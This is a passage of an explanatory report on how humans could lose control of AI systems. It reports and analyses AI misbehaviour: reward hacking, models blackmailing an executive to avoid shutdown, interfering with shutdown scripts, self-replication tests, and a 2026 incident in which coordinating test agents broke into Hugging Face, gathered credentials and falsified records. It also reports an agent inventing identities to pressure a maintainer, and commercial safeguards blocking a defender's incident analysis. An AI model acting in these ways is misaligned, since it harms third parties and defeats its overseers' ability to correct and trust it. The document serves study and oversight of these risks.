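Chatbots move voters less where opinions are firmer. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during real campaigns. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, usually for money. Suppose half the electorate supports a campaign's opponent, the campaign gets 5% of those voters into such a conversation, and one in ten of the voters it reaches switches sides. Then 0.25% of all voters change their vote and the margin moves by half a point, which would decide a very close election. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to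 $74, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning, but also found it harder to reach large numbers of people with chatbots.

Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues argued in January 2026 that groups of AI agents posing as ordinary people could create the appearance of a consensus, which might influence people who would never debate a chatbot. This is plausible, but they did not measure the effect. Whoever controls an assistant that millions of people consult already has an audience and could slant the assistant's answers for years. Experiments with one-off conversations cannot show how much that would change a population's views. On present evidence, AI persuasion could change the result of a close election, and it would become catastrophic only if the winner then used the office to prevent the next election.

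## How humans could lose control of an AI system

In most of the scenarios so far, someone wants the harm or the power it brings. People could also lose control of an AI system without anyone intending it, if the system pursued the wrong goal so capably that they could not stop it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about this in the early decades of computing. The concern rested on theory for most of the time since then, but researchers can now test parts of it in experiments.

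### What counts as losing control

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers an autonomous system out of control whenever people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt it (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). This definition is fairly broad, since it covers a loss of control that lasts only an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a different group of experts, applies the term only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". Yoshua Bengio chaired that review and co-chairs the UN panel, so the definitions probably differ more because the two documents had different purposes than because the experts disagree. The panel was examining an incident that people had already stopped, while the review concentrated on the most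 severe scenarios.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies incidents by whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". In the first case, responders can still work towards regaining it.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions of loss of control for their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found no agreement. They proposed three degrees, based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, and its economic damage is below the level at which US agencies treat an event as national. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and means human extinction. They placed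 12 scenarios from the literature on this scale, using economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. They left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. This is a serious gap, because people could permanently lose the power to govern themselves without dying out.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that hardly anyone defines control before discussing its loss. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires that people can choose and revise their goals, and that they have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates or machines whose goals are compatible with theirs. People lose control if any one of these conditions fails.

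Under this definition, humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and AI with far less than superhuman ability could cause this. The definition is useful for describing slow changes in which institutions stop serving people. It is too broad to base a prohibition on, because farmers also lose control in this sense when a drought ruins their harvest.

Three invented cases show how much depends on the choice of definition.

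| Case | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Stix and colleagues | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent ignores orders for an hour, until engineers cut its power | Yes, for that hour | No | Deviation | Yes, over one task |
| Copies of an agent spread, and removing them takes a year and many billions of dollars | Yes | Yes | Bounded | Yes, over much more |
| Nobody ever regains control, but most people survive | Yes | Yes | Not covered | Yes |

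The first case matters mainly as a precursor. The other two could be catastrophic, but only if a system has a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows this. The UN panel and the international review both describe these conditions.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

A system has a goal, as the term is used here, if it keeps working towards a particular result even when obstacles force it to change its approach. It does not need to be conscious or want anything.

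Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the score is only a measurement of what the developers want. Suppose a coding model earns points when its program passes a set of tests. The developers want a program that works, but the model can earn the same points by recognising the tests and returning the expected answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

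Scores from human judges have the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its training score correctly measures the intended one. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still get through the level, but it was pursuing a goal that had coincided with the intended one only during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and developers may find it hard to notice because the two goals produce identical behaviour until circumstances change.

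Cheating on a test is much less serious than defying humans, but one might lead to the other. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, although it had not been trained to do so. A comparison model that had not been trained on the series never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials.

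A 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found a stronger effect. They gave a model documents about reward hacking and then trained it on real coding tasks that it could cheat on. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the tasks, and in 12% of runs it tried to sabotage the research project's own code. Most of this wider misbehavior disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The problem therefore seems to come partly from what a model learns about itself when it breaks a rule, which developers can influence.

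### Why more capable systems can behave worse

Exploiting a flawed score takes skill, so this kind of failure can become more common as AI systems improve. Some other errors become rarer, since a better model is less likely to misunderstand an instruction or delete the wrong file.

Suppose honest work earns full marks on 80% of tasks, and a loophole earns full marks every time a model finds it. Training will then favour the loophole wherever the model finds it. A weak model that finds it in 1 task out of 100 will do honest work on the other 99. A stronger model that finds it in half of the tasks will cheat on those tasks and score higher.

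In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained neural networks to control cars in simulated traffic. They wanted short journeys but rewarded the networks for the average speed of traffic. Smaller networks drove sensibly, but larger ones learned to block the slip road so that nobody could join the motorway. This kept traffic on the motorway moving fast while other cars waited indefinitely.

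The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reaches a similar conclusion about language models: greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes. It examines how agents in OpenAI's training and tests broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in summer 2026.

### Capability and opportunity

An AI system with a flawed goal can do little damage if it cannot carry out a plan. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks, often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles, and could not combine several dangerous skills over a long period in the real world.

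Part of that judgement is out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra has since worked unaided for hours at a time to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Resisting people who are trying to remove a system is harder, because the system would have to keep adapting to them for weeks or months.

The environment is what a system is connected to and what it is allowed to do there. The review distinguishes the importance of the systems an AI can reach, its access to resources such as the internet or cloud computers, and its permissions, such as authority to make payments. A customer-service chatbot without such access or permissions could have a badly misaligned goal and still be harmless. Companies decide how much access to give and have commercial reasons to give more, because an agent that must ask before every step saves little labour.

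Stix and colleagues argue that these pressures will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. An ordinary malfunction could then cause loss of control, even in a system whose goals were correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes another possibility, that someone deliberately releases a dangerous agent.

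Some critics think that talk of misalignment excuses AI companies, because the companies control the environment in which their systems operate. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the UN panel of turning a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and neglecting established rules on liability. They are right that restricting access is often the quickest remedy, and the panel itself says that the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face showed a neglect of basic cybersecurity. But the poor security that let an agent out of a test does not explain why the agent was trying to get out.

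### Why many goals might lead to the same behaviour

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that many ordinary goals would make an AI system resist its operators. Even a robot built only to win at chess, he wrote, would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special precautions, because it can't win games while it is off and more computing power helps it win. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point as "instrumental convergence", the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. His list includes preserving oneself, acquiring resources, improving technology and keeping one's present goals.

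Almost any task can give an AI agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose an agent is certain to finish its work unless someone turns it off first, and there is a 10% chance that someone will. If disabling the off switch reduces that chance to 1%, the agent's chance of finishing rises from 90% to 99%. A system that always chooses the action most likely to succeed will disable the switch, whether its task is curing a disease or sorting invoices.

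The same reasoning leads a system to resist correction. If engineers plan to give it a different goal, it will judge the plan by its current goal, and by that standard the change is almost always bad.

In this example, the system does better to leave the switch alone if its goal penalizes disobedience by more than 9% of the value of finishing. The argument therefore applies to goals that give obedience too little weight. Its proponents expect AI systems to have such goals because obedience is hard to specify and verify.

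Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this reasoning into theorems in 2021. For example, suppose a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If a goal gives each of the ten outcomes a random value, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so accepting shutdown is the best choice for only one goal in ten. Turner and colleagues proved that similar counting works in a broad class of environments, so that for most goals the best course of action keeps many options open, which they call seeking power.

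### What the theorems assume

The theorems apply to a system that always takes the best possible action in an environment of limited size that it fully knows. They also require the options on one side to match those on the other closely enough for the swapping to work. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many systems that don't always choose the best action.

A bigger problem is that "most" refers to all mathematically possible goals, and no developer would ever train a system to have most of these. If training reliably produced the rare goals that favour accepting shutdown, their rarity would not matter. The theorems give a reason not to expect safe goals to arise by chance, but they do not establish how hard it is to train a system to have them.

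In a 2024 paper, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found support for only part of Bostrom's list. Agents with randomly chosen desires were biased towards keeping those desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but had no general bias towards the other items on the list, such as gaining resources. He concluded that this was weak support at best for the idea that highly capable AI would probably be disastrous.

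The most fundamental objection is that trained models may not pursue goals in this way at all. Turner himself argued in 2022 that trained systems do not generally aim for reward. Reward changes a model's parameters during training, producing a collection of habits that earned reward in the past. Language models have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and their behaviour can change markedly with the wording of a request. Such a system might be helpful in one conversation and hostile in the next without having any lasting aim. Its goals might also end with the task at hand, in which case taking over a data centre would require a lot of effort for very little benefit.

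This objection is a strong argument against the claim that AI systems will inevitably seek power. It is a weaker reason not to worry, because developers now train agents on long tasks that require getting past obstacles, which rewards persistence. Experiments are needed to determine whether these agents learn to treat their own operators as obstacles.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

The best-known experiment came from Anthropic in June 2025. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers, each acting as an email agent at a fictional company. In the main version, the agent's instructions gave it the goal of promoting American competitiveness. Its emails showed that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair, but nobody told the agent to connect the two facts.

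Many models did, and threatened to expose the executive unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 100 times per model.

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it. Some models also blackmailed the executive when their planned replacement had the same goal as they did. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) treats this as evidence against the instrumental explanation, because a system that cared only about its goal should have no reason to resist a replacement that shares it. It proposes instead that the models had learned to comply as a way of handling threats, and switched to coercion when compliance could no longer help. That account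 is speculative, and imitation of human stories would also explain the result. Developers would have to change different things in training depending on which explanation is correct.

### Interference with shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested more directly whether AI models would allow themselves to be shut down. The models worked through simple maths problems. Partway through, they received a message warning that asking for the next problem would start a script that shut down the computer they were working on. The script was in a file that the models could edit.

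OpenAI's o3 prevented its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not mention shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they included an instruction to allow it. Later that year, Palisade reported on more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several sometimes interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, and the highest rate of interference in any setting was 97%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed conflicting instructions as a simpler explanation than self-preservation. The models were told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, and it may have been unclear which instruction took priority. When the researchers specified that shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied every time. Palisade found that clearer wording reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in every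 model.

The dispute shows that the high rates partly reflect ambiguous instructions. But real instructions are often ambiguous too, and an off switch needs to work regardless of earlier instructions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) accepts in its July report that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. In other laboratory tests, models have also undermined the oversight meant to catch such behaviour.

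### Newer results

The models in those experiments are well over a year old, and developers have since used the findings in their work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Claude 4 as the first model family that Anthropic assessed for misalignment while training was still under way. Several problems surfaced, including blackmail.

Newer models have failed in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents. These case studies show that such behaviour can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

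Helping with a fraud and coaching a whistleblower fit the power-seeking argument poorly, because neither obviously helps a model keep running or gain resources. The first looks like too much obedience, and the second looks like acting on a moral judgement that nobody asked for. Misalignment in current systems appears to be a mixture of faults, of which self-preservation is only one.

### Whether the scenarios were too contrived

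In the blackmail experiment, the emails contained a secret, a deadline and almost nothing else of importance, which made the expected next step obvious. The researchers had deliberately ruled out gentler ways of preventing the shutdown, so a model searching for a way to prevent it soon arrived at blackmail. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared such work to the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes and ran too few controls.

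Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to say the situation was real may also have made blackmail more likely.

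Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic assessment of the evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded 19 studies on whether each measured what it set out to measure, measured all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They then rated the evidence for eight properties that could contribute to loss of control.

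| Property | Rating |
|---|---|
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that there is evidence for the property but the evidence has significant flaws. It does not mean that the risk is small. None of the studies scored well on whether their findings would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous behaviours, since no responsible researcher would let a model try them in the real world. They also admit that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours dramatic results.

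Uuk and colleagues' rating for situational awareness is hard to reconcile with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which finds that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. They covered models only up to mid-2025 and worried that models might be repeating memorised facts about themselves, so the later evidence is probably more reliable on this property.

The test scenarios were contrived, so the 96% rate does not measure the chance that an office assistant will blackmail its user. That is a less convincing reason to ignore the behaviour, because agents do so many tasks that they will regularly encounter unusual situations. If agents carry out a billion tasks a day and one in a million creates a similar incentive to cause harm, such situations would arise 1,000 times a day. A model that acted on the incentive 1% of the time would do so ten times a day. Almost all of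 those cases would be minor, and a catastrophe would require one in which the system could also escape correction.

### Copying itself

An agent that could run copies of itself elsewhere would be much harder to stop, which is why the scientists in Beijing put self-replication first on their list of red lines. To replicate, a model has to obtain its own weights, computing power and the money to pay for it, then install a working copy and keep it running.

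In April 2025 the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that test these stages separately. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the evaluations, and on 9 when only their hardest versions were counted. Models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that some cloud companies require and setting up copies that would last.

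In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University had reported more alarming results. An open-weight model from Meta made working copies of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba did so in 90%. But the weights were already on the machine and unprotected, so the models didn't have to complete the stages that would be hardest for a closed model. Uuk and colleagues rated replication as speculative because of conflicting results like these.

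Success at separate stages is a weaker guide to success at the whole process than it seems. If an agent must get through five stages and has a 50% chance at each, it will complete all five about 3% of the time. At 90% per stage, the figure is 59%, so a moderate improvement at each stage can turn a rare success into a likely one. Real stages are not independent, and an agent may be able to try again, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the overall chance of success could change. Models showed enough skill at breaking into networks in late 2026 to suggest that they would now do much better on several stages than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

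### From a flawed goal to a system that nobody can stop

A hypothetical web-hosting company uses an agent to keep its customers' sites online. Training has rewarded the agent for measured uptime, the share of checks that a site responds to.

| Step | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|
| The agent learns to maximise the measured figure, whatever its operators intend | Yes. Models exploit flawed scores both in training and in tests |
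| The company lets it rent computers, spend money and change settings without approval | Yes, in part. Businesses already give agents some of these permissions |
| Staff schedule a shutdown for an upgrade, and the agent disables it because an outage would lower the figure | Only in laboratory tests, and partly because of ambiguous instructions |
| It starts copies of itself on computers outside the company | Only in parts. Models have completed many of the stages in tests, and agents have entered another company's systems |
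| The copies find money and computing power, and keep running for months while people search for them | No |
| New copies appear faster than people can remove the old ones | No |

In the last step, the copies spread like an epidemic, so their number grows only if each one, before somebody removes it, makes more than one lasting copy.

The case is most likely to fail at the fifth step. A frontier model needs expensive specialised chips. Most of these are in data centres whose owners can see who is using them and cut off a customer. The copies would have to pay for this computing or steal it, month after month, without being noticed, while cloud companies, banks and police used AI systems of similar ability to look for them. The copies would also have to keep pursuing the same goal, since copies that developed different goals might interfere with one another or be easier to find.

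Those obstacles depend on hardware staying scarce and on people being willing to switch the agent off. A smaller model that ran on ordinary computers could hide in far more places, though it would be less capable. If hospitals and banks relied on the hosting company's agent by the time anyone noticed the problem, its operators might hesitate to shut it down at the second or third step, while they still could.

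## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 showed

In the summer of 2026, some of the steps in the web-hosting example happened at a real company. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. Both companies published accounts of the incident, and OpenAI let outside researchers read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to make so much public. The record is unusually detailed, but most of it comes from OpenAI, which has a stake in how people interpret it.

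### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour back to 8 May, during training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent spent a long time trying to get online and failed. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents to upload it. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found the note and began leaving their own notes there. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission.

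OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the later trouble did not grasp what these signs meant. On 27 June an automated alert led staff to agents misusing the server during a test of hacking skills. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, found that agents had gained administrator rights, cancelled their credentials and added restrictions. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

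In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. By 8 July some agents stuck on their tasks had set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. On 11 July they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's computers. In under 13 hours they went from initial access to one part of its systems to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

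Three days later, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's research systems. On 19 July they gained full control of a group of its computers, and a security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was responsible.

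### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, but OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test.

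Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grader worked. OpenAI had first said that they were after the test's solutions. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes within hours of setting up the message board, but they believed that the grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a code by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

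Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents also divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but give the group useful information, and several crashed or ended their own runs this way. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the power-seeking argument's prediction that agents will try to preserve themselves. The argument's prediction that agents will acquire resources has more support, since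 OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group later.

At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. When agents wrote down a reason, it was always to fool the automated grader, not people. But people rely on the same records to find out what an agent did, so if the technique worked on a larger scale, it could mislead them too, whatever the motive.

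Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined it, although they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. One hesitated over causing unauthorised harm but carried on after another agent posted "GO". A few refused, and one of these left after writing that the others' break-in was "clearly unethical".

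Wijk and colleagues discuss the limits of these findings at length. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. It was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also agreed the scope of the investigation with them and could remove confidential information from the published version. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from a copy of the message board. Claims about why agents acted as they did are based on a smaller number of passages, many of which an AI system picked out.

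### What the agents damaged

The agents got into a limited set of Hugging Face's internal data and took several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets on its platform. OpenAI later added that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also edited some private code, but the change never reached a product. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services during the attack. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and call in outside specialists. No injuries were reported, and OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

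When Hugging Face investigated, its staff wanted AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The leading commercial models unexpectedly blocked the requests, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. In this case, a precaution against misuse hindered the response to a different danger, and the company relied on a kind of model that worries many advocates of red lines.

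### The British and Australian incidents

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that its own tests had gone wrong. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unsanctioned actions. The tests placed few restrictions on the agents and gave them a way to reach real outside systems.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. According to the institute's account, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to real people, which the institute had never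 seen an agent do. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, according to Alspach's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (2026).

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay may matter more than the breach, because a government cannot respond to an incident it does not know about.

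### The UN panel's reading

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September, the same day that heads of government called for control of frontier AI. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Yoshua Bengio said that all three conditions for loss of control (the wrong goal, enough skill and a permissive environment) had been met "in a real system, not a laboratory".

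The panel's default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic security and that safeguards are not improving as fast as the models. Its more serious worry is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, even improved versions of today's safeguards might fail once agents can understand them and plan around them.

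The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and did not predict that one would happen. It also did not find this uncertainty reassuring, and said that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. Both judgments are sound. A single incident in one company's test environment is poor evidence of how often such incidents will happen. The agents were also trying to pass a test, so shutting them down is weak evidence that people could shut down agents with a reason to resist.

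### The case that the companies were careless

In their October critique, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson reject the panel's emphasis and argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". They say OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They ask why the panel picked this case, and suspect that treating agents as a new class of risk distracts from who built the system and what incentive the builder had to secure it. They would rather hold companies liable for harm, which can be done without settling whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

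Tucker and colleagues also object to how investigators read the agents' messages. They argue that an agent's written reasoning is text that is plausible given its training and context, and that inferring intentions from it is a mistake. The panel had said that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues think it forgot this when it described agents as willingly making a "sacrifice" for the group.

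Techdirt similarly complains that press talk of agents "going rogue" makes for good headlines but obscures more important matters. It still takes the incidents seriously, and adds one in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI, it says, seems to have known about this for months before it became public. Others have reached similar verdicts on the break-in. The security company Recorded Future titled its analysis *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, and an expert interviewed by Scientific American thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he admitted he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up.

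OpenAI's timeline supports much of this. Its staff had linked the misuse of the server to the test by 27 June and let the test continue. The company restarted testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over the server. It had monitoring software that reads agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate the software's abilities, since the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight, but OpenAI is still in effect admitting that a precaution was available.

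### What would separate the two readings

Part of the disagreement is over what "built to do" means. The agents did not do what OpenAI had told them to do. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and they discussed this rule extensively while looking for ways around it. If "built to do" instead means what their training had rewarded, Tucker and colleagues are describing what this field calls misalignment. Their warning about reading intentions into text is fair, and it weakens claims about sacrifice or excitement. It doesn't apply to Hugging Face's logs, which record what the agents did.

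If the main cause was a badly designed test, the same agents should behave well when their tasks are possible, the rules are clear and they can give up without penalty. If training gave them a lasting tendency to cheat, some should still look for ways out under those conditions. Running the research model again under those conditions would test this directly, but the investigators never had access to it, and OpenAI locked it away after the incident. The investigation's scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse.

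OpenAI has published results from a test it designed after the incident. A model's tendency to attack the infrastructure around it fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's users get. This suggests that simple measures would have prevented most of the trouble, though they might not have prevented all of it. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten attackers, and the message board at the centre of the incident began with a single agent.

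OpenAI's findings support the panel's view. OpenAI found that complex cheating, which training had rewarded, and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This makes it hard to treat the July break-in as a quirk of one test. The British incident is further evidence, because a different organisation ran the tests and Anthropic's models misbehaved too. However, those tests were also permissive, so poor test design could have contributed to both incidents. Similar behaviour in routine work, at a company that had taken every reasonable precaution, would be much stronger evidence of a fault in training.

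Both readings can be true of the same incident. OpenAI chose how to train the agents as well as how to contain them, so a fault in their goals does not excuse the company. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that stronger security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If carelessness was the main cause, such incidents should become rare at companies that fear being sued and take security seriously. If the main cause was how the agents were trained, incidents should continue even at those companies and become harder to contain.

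### How far the incidents were from a catastrophe

The Hugging Face incident went further towards a lasting loss of control than any laboratory experiment had, but it stopped well short of one.

| Step | Did it happen? | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue an aim their operators did not intend | Yes | Little. OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to the tests |
| They gain access that nobody gave them | Yes, at OpenAI, Hugging Face and other services | Hugging Face cut them off after about two days |
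| They hide what they are doing | In part | They falsified records only in small trials |
| They resist being stopped | Not recorded | OpenAI's staff could end the test runs |
| They copy their own models to outside computers | Not recorded | The agents depended on models that OpenAI was running |
| They survive for months while people hunt for them | No | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives |
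| They cause deaths or bring down essential services | No | They were after a test score |

The fourth row needs some care because OpenAI could have ended the tests on any day in June or July, but for weeks it did not realise that it should. Chin and colleagues consider sensing, deciding and intervening essential to control. Here sensing and deciding failed, and intervening worked once somebody tried it, though it took time. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, and on 29 July found one more version still running.

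Luck helped limit what the agents did. Early on 12 July, a large share of their runs ended at almost the same moment, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the investigators do not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the agents had found nothing there that would help them with the grader. By then they had credentials to many of the company's systems, which an agent with a more destructive aim could have used to tamper with software that other developers download.

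The agents' dependence on OpenAI's computers was a firmer limit. However widely they spread through other companies' systems, they could act only through a model that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI could stop them all by switching it off. That would not have worked if the agents had first copied the model's weights to computers outside OpenAI's control.

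## Loss of control through self-improvement and growing dependence

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. But people could also lose control of AI systems that never leave their developers' data centres. AI research might speed up until the people in charge no longer understand what they are approving. Or companies, governments and individuals might gradually hand over work to AI until human wishes have little effect on what happens.

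### How AI research could feed on itself

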